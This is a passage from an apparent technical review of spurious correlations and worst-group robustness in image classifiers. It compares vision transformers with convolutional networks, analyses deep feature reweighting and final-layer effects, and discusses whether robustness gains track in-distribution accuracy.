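Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks across the pretrained models they surveyed. On the blond-hair version of CelebA, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the highest base worst-group accuracy, at 51%. But the ResNet-50 settings that Izmailov and colleagues used suited some of the transformers poorly, while Ghosal and colleagues' settings may have favoured transformers.

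### Global attention as an explanation

Ghosal and colleagues propose that transformers owe their robustness to global attention, meaning attention that isn't limited to nearby patches. In each attention calculation, the network computes three vectors from every patch i, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then updates the patch with a weighted average of all the values:

    a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)
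    update for patch i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and a_ij is the attention weight from patch i to patch j. The network also has a *class token*, an extra vector that takes part in attention and that the last layer uses to classify the image.

Ghosal and colleagues first support their explanation with attention maps from a ViT-Base fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They combined the attention weights of successive layers and marked, for each of the 576 patches in an image, the patches it attended to most. In the examples they show, almost all patches attended most to the same few places, such as the beak, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. But a few examples can't show how often this happens, and they made no comparable maps for the convolutional networks.

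The second is an ablation of networks fine-tuned with normal attention. At test time only, they stopped each patch from attending to patches beyond a chosen distance, but let the class token attend to everything. As they shortened the distance, worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every test image in the smallest group.

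This result shows that the trained network depends on long-range attention, but not that long-range attention makes it more robust than a convolutional network. The weights had adapted to global attention during pretraining and fine-tuning, so the mask gave later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Almost any damage of this kind would probably reduce accuracy most on the hardest group. A better test would be to pretrain and fine-tune one transformer with local attention and another with global attention, then compare their robustness.

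Other results also count against global attention as the main explanation. DeiT has the same attention mechanism as ViT but scored far below the BiT networks on Waterbirds, so global attention is not enough for robustness. ConvNeXt-Large uses local filters and no attention but matched ViT-Base, so a high score doesn't require global attention either. Attention might still help a network make better use of extensive pretraining, which would fit most of Ghosal and colleagues' results, but their experiments don't isolate that effect.

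### Attention to annotations in chest X-rays

Long-range attention can also pick out irrelevant parts of an image, such as the text that hospitals print in the corners of chest X-rays. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for *attention heads* that focus on this text. A head is one of several attention calculations that each transformer layer runs in parallel. ViT-Base has 144 heads in total.

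One attention head focused much more on single patches than any other head did. On an X-ray with text in the top-left corner, 34.6% of the class token's attention in this head went to one patch of the text. If attention were spread evenly over the 196 patches, each would get 0.5%.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then examined 200 X-rays from a Covid-19 collection. They counted an image as affected if the head's average attention to the top-left corner was more than twice its average attention to the central region, their stand-in for the lungs. By this measure, 62% of the images were affected. They repeated the search in two other transformers, DeiT-Base and ViT-Large, and found similar heads that focused on the corner in 88% and 80% of the images, respectively. The original head also focused on the corner in 79% of 200 images from a second X-ray dataset.

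To check that the text was the cause, the researchers painted over the corner to match the surrounding image. The head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in affected images and hardly changed in the others, so the head responds to the text or something very close to it.

The evidence that the text influences the diagnosis is weak. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a ViT fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, which changed the predicted diagnosis for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads with unusually focused attention raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the classifier had relied on these heads to read the text, one would expect the diagnosis to change more often for affected images than for the others.

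They conclude that many other heads carry the same information, so removing a few makes no difference. The results are also consistent with the simpler explanation that the classifier makes little use of the text. The head focused on corner text in a ViT pretrained only on ordinary photographs, so it may be a general detector of small, high-contrast details rather than a shortcut learned from a correlation with disease. Fine-tuning the whole network hardly changed its behaviour (the affected share went from 61.5% to 62.5%), but they used only 200 images.

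The study included no convolutional networks, so it can't show that transformers are more prone to this problem. It also provides little information about the effect of size. ViT-Large had a higher affected share than ViT-Base, but DeiT-Base, which is the same size as ViT-Base, had the highest of all. The study is most useful as a warning about attention maps. If a head can focus on corner text without measurably affecting the diagnosis, attention to a bird's beak doesn't prove that a network uses the beak to classify the bird.

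### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Mehta and colleagues froze their pretrained networks, which removes most of the uncertainty about fine-tuning. They compared a convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF, with a transformer, ViT-B/16, that has about the same number of parameters. On Waterbirds, the two were within a point of each other with ImageNet pretraining. With SWAG pretraining, the convolutional network led by 5 to 6 points, with or without further training on ImageNet.

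The largest networks in that study were also close, and neither family led consistently. RegNetY-128GF led ViT-H/14 by about 2 points with SWAG alone but trailed it by about 3 after further training on ImageNet. With ImageNet pretraining, the frozen ViT-B/16 scored about 21 points higher than the fine-tuned DeiT-Base. Some of the weakness that Ghosal and colleagues found in transformers may therefore arise during fine-tuning, although the two studies may have used different pretrained weights.

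LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned whole networks with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of passes over the training data. They compared ConvNeXt-V2, an updated version of ConvNeXt, with Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows between layers. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and some of their sizes match closely. The Tiny versions have 28 or 29 million parameters, and the Base versions have about 88 million.

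The two families differed in accuracy, but their accuracy changed similarly with model size, and the same class-balancing methods did well or badly in both. On CelebA, for example, sampling the two classes at equal rates made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training in both Swin and ConvNeXt-V2. These similarities suggest that findings about size and training can carry over from one family to the other.

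The comparison by LaBonte and colleagues doesn't settle which family is more robust. They weren't trying to rank the two, and they published the Swin accuracies only as plots. The pretraining method may also have differed, even with the same images, because the designers of ConvNeXt-V2 developed it together with masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

The pretraining method can matter a great deal even when the architecture is the same. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs. The first learned from labels, the second used masked autoencoding, and the third used DINO, in which a network learns to match another network's output for altered versions of the same image.

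They removed each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct label fell. This measures the effect of a patch on the prediction, which attention maps don't. They then calculated

    reliance outside the object = average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box
                                  / average fall for patches inside it

On the 26,317 images that all three versions classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.54 for training on labels, 0.61 for masked autoencoding and 0.33 for DINO. The training method alone changed reliance on the surroundings by a factor of almost two. The ratio is only a rough measure of spurious reliance, since some boxes are inaccurate and the area outside them can contain legitimate evidence. ImageNet also has no minority groups in which a known correlation fails to hold. Still, these results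 show that a difference between a DINO transformer and a ResNet trained on labels could be due to training rather than architecture.

A fair test of the two families would have to use the same pretraining images, labels, method, augmentation and image resolution for both, and report computation as well as parameters. A ViT-B/16 has the same number of weights in its attention layers whether the image is 224 or 384 pixels wide, but it processes 196 patches at the smaller size and 576 at the larger. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ greatly in how much image detail they receive and how much computation they use.

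Fine-tuning vision transformers and convolutional networks with identical settings can favour the family for which those settings were originally chosen. A fairer comparison would give each network the same number of tuning trials and choose the best settings by the same rule. Using average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy as that rule can change which network is selected.

The test should also cover several model sizes, because the ranking can depend on which sizes are compared. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-Tiny performed worse than every BiT model on Waterbirds, while ViT-Small outperformed them all. The test should include tasks whose classes are absent from the pretraining data as well.

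## Whether the harm lies in the features or in the final layer

The two sides of the debate about model size mostly measure different things. Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group error, which can come from weak core features or from a final layer that gives those features too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues compared DFR scores, which mainly reflect the features.

A simple model shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions as networks grow. Suppose a network predicts the label y from the sign of a score, with y and the spurious attribute a both +1 or −1:

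    score = c + k·a

Here c is the evidence about the core feature, with mean μ·y and a standard deviation of 1, and k is the influence of the spurious attribute. In the minority groups a is the opposite of y, so their accuracy is

    as trained:                     Φ(μ − k)
    with the influence of a removed:  Φ(μ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that enlarging a network raised μ from 1.0 to 1.3 and k from 0.5 to 1.0. Minority accuracy as trained would fall from 69% to 62%, while accuracy after correction would rise from 84% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a larger network can represent the core feature better and still do worse on the minority.

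### Correcting a trained model without changing its features

In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argue that the bias of an overparameterized model can lie entirely in its classification layer. They trained models with ERM on CelebA and Waterbirds, then tried two corrections that left the embeddings unchanged.

One was to refit the final layer on data from which they had removed many examples of the dominant groups, much as DFR does. The other kept the final layer and changed the cut-off for its score f(x). Instead of predicting the positive class whenever the score is above zero, the corrected model uses a separate threshold for each value of the spurious attribute:

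    predict the positive class if f(x) > t_a

They chose the thresholds on a validation set. This works if the spurious attribute shifts all scores by about the same amount, and Menon and colleagues found a consistent shift between groups. In the simple model above, setting t_a to k·a removes the shift exactly.

Both corrections were competitive with methods that change training. Menon and colleagues also varied model complexity and found that, after correction, more complex models can have lower worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite on the same two datasets. Menon and colleagues' result supports the view that larger models can learn useful features even when their final layers use them badly.

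The two results are not exactly comparable, because Menon and colleagues corrected models trained with ERM, while the harm from size appeared in models trained with reweighting. They also limit their claim to "certain settings". The threshold method needs the spurious attribute of every new image, so someone would have to determine whether a bird is on land or water before the model could classify it. Refitting the final layer requires group labels only for the images used in the refit.

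### The gap between base and DFR accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues measured the gap by scoring the same ResNet-50s before and after DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for most entries. Reweighting here means sampling every group equally often.

| Training | Waterbirds, base | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, base | CelebA, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
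| Reweighting | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Reweighting, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

On CelebA, base accuracy varies by 47 points between training methods, but accuracy after DFR varies by only 6. The ERM network does worse than guessing on its worst group, yet a linear layer can use its embedding to classify hair colour correctly for 89.4% of that network's worst group. In the simple model, the ERM scores correspond to a μ of about 1.35 and a k of about 0.85 on Waterbirds, and a μ of about 1.25 and a k of about 1.4 on CelebA. The CelebA network therefore seems to represent its core feature almost as well as the Waterbirds network does, but to rely much more on the spurious attribute.

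The reweighting rows are the most relevant to Sagawa and colleagues, who found the harm in large reweighted models that fitted all their training data. On CelebA, training to the end instead of stopping early lowered base accuracy by about 35 points and accuracy after DFR by about 4. On Waterbirds, it lowered base accuracy by about 10 points and left accuracy after DFR roughly unchanged. Most of the damage from long training was therefore in the final layer. The 4-point drop after DFR on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs, so the features may have deteriorated slightly too.

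The final layer explains less of the problem on some other datasets. For BERT on MultiNLI, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.5% to 72.6%. The remaining 27% error suggests that the features themselves, or at least the part of them that a linear layer can use, are a serious limit. DFR helped more on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 61.0% to 78.8%.

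Izmailov and colleagues also varied *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, from zero to 0.01. With no weight decay, the CelebA network had the lowest base worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best, but the highest accuracy after DFR. Choosing a setting by base accuracy would therefore reject the one with the best features. On Waterbirds, zero weight decay also gave relatively low base accuracy and close to the best accuracy after DFR. Using some weight decay clearly improved the features only on FMOW.

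This may help explain an earlier result about size. Sagawa and colleagues applied a similar penalty to their reweighted models, strong enough to stop them from fitting every training example. It lowered the worst-group error of large models on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, although average error rose. With this penalty, larger models did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds but could still do worse on CelebA and the simulated data. If weight decay acts on reweighted networks as it did on Izmailov and colleagues' ERM networks, the improvement on CelebA came mostly from a better final layer. Nobody has checked this on the networks of different widths.

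### Why the final layer goes wrong

Memorization is one possible cause, because once a network fits the minority training images, further training does little to increase its reliance on the core feature. If memorization were the main cause, refitting the final layer on unseen images should help, even if those images had the same imbalance as the training set.

For ordinarily trained networks of standard size, the benefit of retraining the final layer comes mostly from better group balance. When Hill and colleagues matched the amount of data and the group balance, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely tracked that of ERM on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with correlations above 0.9.

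Hill and colleagues first suspected that the final layer was bad because of *neural collapse*, in which the training embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point. Majority images would largely determine where that point lies, making the final layer wrong for new minority images. To test this, they compared the spread of embeddings within and between classes on four benchmarks. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training, so imbalanced data appears to be enough to produce a bad final layer under ERM. They did not test very wide reweighted models, where memorization may matter more.

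Balancing the classes can also make the groups more balanced, even without group labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports that retraining on class-balanced data reached 94% of DFR's performance on average over four datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing. In CelebA's validation split, for example, there are about 45 non-blond men for every blond man. Discarding non-blond people until the two hair colours are equally common reduces that ratio to about 8, because the people discarded come from the two largest groups.

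Theory suggests that requiring a perfect fit can also cause the failure. *Malign Overfitting (2022)* studies classifiers that should be *invariant*, meaning roughly that their performance should not depend on the spurious attribute. It proves that, in a simple setting, no learning rule that fits every training example can produce an invariant classifier, however small the margin of the fit. An algorithm that accepts some training errors does learn one in the same setting, so the inputs contain the information needed for a good classifier.

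### The missing test on networks of different widths

Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiment does not show whether the wider networks had worse features or worse final layers. Applying DFR to every network in the series would largely answer this question.

No published study appears to have done this for networks that start from random weights and differ only in width. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* trained randomly initialized networks of different widths and depths, but it reports the worst-group error of the models as trained. Menon and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest substitute, because it combines a range of model complexities with a correction to the final layer.

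Indirect evidence suggests that the harm on CelebA lies in the final layer. Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a high DFR score on CelebA even when it started from random weights, and their pretrained ResNet-50 still had a high score after training to the end with reweighting. But neither network combined random weights with reweighting, and neither was part of a series of networks of different widths.

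The answer is probably different for networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 did poorly in that setting even after DFR. With fewer than 5,000 training images and no pretraining, weak features are a large part of the problem regardless of the final layer.

In the missing experiment, a lower DFR score for wider networks could reflect a harder regression instead of poorer features, because the widest network in the CelebA series has an embedding 96 times as long as the narrowest. Reducing every embedding to the same length before the regression would help separate these explanations, but it could also discard useful information from the wide networks.

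### Core and spurious information in the same units

DFR can change the weight of each number in an embedding, but it can't change what the number measures. If one number responds to both the bird and the background, the final layer has to keep or discard both together. Chew and Wang measured how much this matters on their images that join a digit, the spurious part, to a photograph, the core part. They replaced one part at a time with the same part of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed:

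    core share = average of  E_core / (E_core + E_spurious)

E_core is the change in output after replacing the photograph, and E_spurious is the change after replacing the digit. A network that ignored the digit would have a core share of 100%.

| Network | Core share of the prediction |
|---|---|
| ERM, no spurious correlation in training | 95.6% |
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
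| DFR, last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| Learned weighting of positions instead of averaging | 95.2% |

DFR removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit. Replacing average pooling with a learned weighting removed almost all of it without retraining the convolutional layers. The network therefore contained the core information, but part of it was hard to separate from the spurious information by the time it reached the final layer.

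The remaining problem looks smaller when measured by accuracy. On these images, the learned weighting beat DFR by only 3.4 points in minority-group accuracy, while their core shares differ by almost 14 points. A network can apparently still make considerable use of the spurious part without changing many of its answers.

A linear layer can sometimes separate two features even when every unit mixes them. Suppose one unit measures c + s and another measures c + 2s, where c is the core signal and s the spurious one. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives c. But if each unit has independent noise with variance σ², the result has noise with variance 5σ², compared with σ² for a unit that measured c alone. Separating the signals also requires accurate weights, which are hard to estimate from a small balanced set. This may be why DFR helps a great deal even when most units are mixed,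 but still leaves some reliance on the spurious attribute.

The remedy depends on the two features being in different parts of the image. When Chew and Wang tested coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers exactly the same pixels as the digit, the learned weighting did only about as well as DFR.

### Core features in earlier layers

Information can also become harder to use before the pooling step, as a network discards details it doesn't need to predict the training labels. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the new classifier use features from every layer of a ResNet-50. They first fitted a linear classifier to all the features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful ones towards zero. They then kept the features with the largest weights and trained the new classifier on those, using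 group-balanced data both times.

Averaged over five runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% with DFR to 88.6% on CelebA, and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. It fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The CelebA gain is clearer, but the 86.0% baseline is below the 89.4% that Izmailov and colleagues obtained from ordinary DFR on the same architecture. Most of the selected features still came from the later layers, so these results are only modest evidence that the final embedding loses core information.

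Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a frozen network and found larger effects in some cases. With all the held-out data, the best earlier layer beat the final embedding by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on a version of CelebA with several spurious attributes. On Waterbirds, the final embedding scored 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.0% for the layer before it.

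The difference grew when good data were scarce. With 3% or less of the held-out data, earlier layers led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on standard CelebA. When Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on the original imbalanced training images and used held-out data only to choose among them, the lead was 7.7 points on Waterbirds (87.1% against 79.4%) and 26 on CelebA (82.0% against 56.0%). Since the gap on Waterbirds nearly vanishes with enough suitable data, the final embedding on that dataset still contains the information about the bird, but in a form that is harder for a classifier to find.

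Uselis and Oh suggest that memorization may contribute. For each group in the two CelebA tasks, they compared the distances between training and test embeddings with the distances among the training embeddings. In the minority groups, the two sets of distances differed more in the final embedding than in earlier layers. This would be expected if the last layers treated the memorized minority images differently from new ones. If so, bad features and a bad final layer are harder to separate than the DFR score implies, because the feature extractor can supply the patterns that make memorization possible.

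### Differences between sizes and architectures

Architecture seems to affect how much the final embedding loses. In Uselis and Oh's tests with all the held-out data, using an earlier layer helped ResNets much more than vision transformers:

| Dataset | Gain for ResNet | Gain for ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.8 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 with image noise | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
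| CIFAR-100 with image noise | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests involve noise rather than a spurious correlation, so only the first row bears directly on the question. Uselis and Oh also used publicly available trained networks, so the ResNets and transformers may differ in size and training as well as architecture.

Average pooling could make DFR underestimate core features more in ResNets than in vision transformers that classify from the class token. ResNets, unlike these transformers, average over positions just before the final layer, and may lose more usable information there. If they do, comparisons of DFR scores slightly favour the transformers.

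There is less evidence about size. Chew and Wang's method outperformed DFR on small, medium and large versions of three convolutional families (ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet). Larger convolutional networks therefore still have the problem, but Chew and Wang were checking that their method works generally, not measuring how mixing changes with size. Uselis and Oh found almost no gain from earlier layers for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and large gains for a ResNet-18 on coloured digits. The two networks were trained on different tasks, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of size.

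## Whether gains from scale follow in-distribution accuracy

Larger pretrained networks usually classify ordinary test images more accurately, which may fully explain why they learn better core features. If so, architecture and size affect core features only by changing in-distribution accuracy. A large and a small network with the same average in-distribution accuracy would represent the bird equally well, and any other change that raised accuracy by the same amount would improve core features as much as adding parameters.

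The best support for this view is the survey by Izmailov and colleagues, in which both convolutional networks and transformers with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher DFR scores. However, this is a correlation across networks that also differ in pretraining, and it is much weaker for worst-group accuracy before DFR.

### Accuracy on the line

The idea comes from general research on how models perform when the test data differ from the training data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line of the form

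    Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ used earlier, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this *probit scale*, going from 84% to 97.7% is the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on the new data accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the latter. For 162 models trained on FMOW satellite images and tested on later ones, the figure was 98.4%.

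In their tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, changing the model size, regularization, length of training or amount of training data moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not visibly off it.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so pretraining had an effect that in-distribution accuracy did not capture. None of their tests deliberately reversed a correlation in the training data, as the minority groups of Waterbirds do.

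### The fits for worst-group accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of their survey, using ordinary percentages instead of the probit scale. In-distribution accuracy is always measured before DFR. The slope is how many points worst-group accuracy rises for each extra point of in-distribution accuracy, and r² is the share of the variation between networks that the line accounts for.

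| Dataset | Base worst-group accuracy: slope | r² | DFR worst-group accuracy: slope | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| WILDS-FMOW | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR scores rose almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy. The most accurate networks also had the best DFR scores.

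The fits for base worst-group accuracy look nearly as good, with r² at 0.9, but the relationship is weak in some ranges. Many Waterbirds networks had a base worst-group accuracy of about 20%, largely regardless of their average accuracy. The best CelebA networks, which scored between 40% and 50%, showed a similar pattern. A line can fit well overall because the weakest networks do badly on both measures, yet be little help in choosing between two good networks.

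On CelebA, for example, the model with the highest base worst-group accuracy was a ResNet-101, at 51%. Its average accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt-XLarge. Given the fitted slope, it should have scored about three points below ConvNeXt-XLarge on the worst group. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, because the worst group, blond men, is so small that a score near 50% probably has a standard error of nearly four points.

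FMOW fits the general pattern that Miller and colleagues found, but a network can score highly on it without ignoring the region. FMOW's DFR scores also follow the line slightly less closely than its base scores do.

On CXR-14, the line explains hardly any of the variation in DFR scores. This is weak evidence against the link, because the dataset has no balanced set on which to run DFR properly. The base fit is also hard to interpret, because the two measures overlap. The in-distribution score is the AUC for all sick patients, which averages the AUCs for those with and without a chest drain, weighted by the number of patients in each group. In the validation split, 204 of the 504 sick patients have no drain, so their AUC gets about 40% of the weight.

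### How much of the link is arithmetic

Average accuracy includes the minority groups on the other datasets too, so some connection with worst-group accuracy is automatic. On Waterbirds it is weak. Suppose a network gets 99% of the majority images right and 50% of the images in both minority groups. The majority groups make up 95% of the training set, so its in-distribution accuracy is

    0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 96.5%

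A network with 97% accuracy on the majority groups and 88% on the minority groups can have the same average accuracy as a network whose worst-group accuracy is 38 points lower. High average accuracy therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on the minority groups.

Real networks can differ in this way. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 98.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) lists a ViT-Base with an average accuracy of 96.75% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, the same figure that Ghosal and colleagues reported. The transformer's worst-group accuracy was about 14 points higher, although it was less accurate on in-distribution data if both averages weight the groups as in training.

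The arithmetic matters even less for the DFR fits, because a network's average accuracy depends on its original final layer, which DFR discards. No formula therefore connects that accuracy to the DFR result.

### Why DFR scores might follow the line more closely

The simple model used earlier for the final layer suggests an explanation. In that model, μ is the strength of the evidence about the core feature and k is the influence of the spurious attribute a. If 95% of the images are in majority groups, then

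    in-distribution accuracy = 0.95 · Φ(μ + k) + 0.05 · Φ(μ − k)

For a given μ, this is highest when k = ln(19)/(2μ), or about 1.47/μ. The clearer the evidence about the bird, the less a network gains from using the background. If every network used this value of k, the results would be:

| μ | In-distribution accuracy | Minority accuracy as trained | Minority accuracy with the influence of a removed |
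|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.0% | 32% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 97.9% | 70% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 99.2% | 90% | 98% |

All three accuracies rise together because they all depend on μ. Between the first and last rows, accuracy after correction rises by about 4.2 points for each point of in-distribution accuracy, close to the slope of 3.9 for DFR on Waterbirds. This agreement is partly luck, because the model does worse on minority accuracy as trained, where it gives a slope of about 18 and the fitted slope is 8.3.

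Real training does not always reach the best k, and in-distribution accuracy is not very sensitive to k. With μ at 1.5, raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers minority accuracy from 84% to 50%, but in-distribution accuracy only changes from 97.0% to 97.4%, and accuracy after correction stays at 93%. Average accuracy can therefore be a good measure of feature quality but reveal little about how the final layer uses the features. The Waterbirds and CelebA survey shows roughly this pattern.

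### Curved and inverse relationships

Later studies found that the straight line often fails when the training data contain a spurious correlation. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets and compared accuracy on majority and minority examples. On the three datasets that had a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, plotting one accuracy against the other gave a curve they call a "moon shape". Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, but past a turning point both improved together.

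The probit scale straightened the relationship on the three datasets without a spurious correlation but not on the other three. To test the cause, Liang and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 images that differed only in how strongly the label correlated with an irrelevant attribute. The relationship curved more as this correlation grew stronger.

The trained models' accuracies lie along a curve, though this isn't mathematically necessary. Choosing at random between two of the models for each image would give accuracies on the straight line between theirs. Varying the odds would produce points beside the curve, where none of the trained models fall.

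These results partly support the view that architecture matters only through its effect on accuracy. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, models with different architectures, training settings and training times all lay on the same curve relating majority and minority accuracy. If that held everywhere, changing the architecture would only move a model along the curve. But an increase in majority accuracy could raise or lower minority accuracy, depending on where the model started.

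Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases in which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, they retrained only the final layer of ten DenseNet-121s, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers that shared a feature extractor, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on data from the new hospital. The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, so they also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features from one another. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed the inverse pattern clearly, along with a region in which both accuracies rose together.

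They also recorded accuracy after every pass of training on five other datasets and found inverse patterns on four. On Waterbirds, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test data typically peaked at different points in training. Choosing between training methods by in-distribution accuracy involved the same trade-off.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of the models they compared. Architectures differ in overall performance, which can hide a decline within each one. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the Camelyon17 classifiers trained for ten passes, with all the feature extractors together, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. The same objection applies to Izmailov and colleagues' survey, which compares many architectures after a fixed length of training.

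This dispute affects advice about model size. Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse relationships in a large study of fine-tuned networks. As quoted by Teney and colleagues, they advised against reducing a model's capacity to improve performance on shifted data, and recommended improving in-distribution accuracy instead. Teney and colleagues reply that a positive relationship can turn negative as accuracy rises, so the advice can fail when a model is already accurate. They also prove that, in a simple linear regression, adding a spurious feature reduces error on in-distribution data but increases it on data where the feature has become misleading. Bombari and Mondelli's result about tuning the ridge penalty, described earlier, involves a similar trade-off.

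Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that label noise combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features can also make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions. A model needs spare capacity to fit wrong labels, so larger models are probably more susceptible to this effect, at least without regularization. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, but nobody seems to have measured whether there are enough of them to matter.

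Two papers from 2025 question the benchmarks on which out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks do not change spurious correlations in a way that harms the model. If so, the linear trend would be weak evidence about spurious features, because a model could keep using them successfully on the new data.

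*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding subsets of the test data on which the positive relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from that research, in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

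The first criticism applies less to Waterbirds and CelebA, whose minority groups reverse the correlation. The second still applies, because worst-group accuracy can miss a model's reliance on unlabelled attributes, such as human faces in Waterbirds.

Most of this evidence concerns models as trained, so it doesn't refute the DFR result. In the Camelyon17 experiment, the inverse patterns come entirely from the final layer, because the classifiers in each group shared exactly the same features but had very different accuracies at the new hospital. DFR retrains the final layer, so it would have given every classifier in a group the same score.

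### Whether accuracy is the cause

Even a perfect linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and DFR score would not show that higher accuracy produces better core features, because pretraining can raise both. For example, a network that learned bird species from ImageNet-22k should classify in-distribution Waterbirds images more accurately and have a higher DFR score, whatever its size.

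On Waterbirds, most networks already had their information about birds before fine-tuning gave them any accuracy on the task. This suggests that in-distribution accuracy is more a result of good features than a cause of them.

Changes to a single network separate the two measures more directly. When Izmailov and colleagues measured DFR scores throughout ordinary training, five passes through the data were enough for a nearly optimal score on every image dataset. Longer training generally left the score unchanged, even where it made the base model worse. Weight decay can also move the two measures in opposite directions. For BERT-Base on MultiNLI, increasing it from 0 to 1 lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 81.4% but raised the DFR score from 73.8% to 74.6%. That gain is small enough to be noise, but the line would predict a drop.

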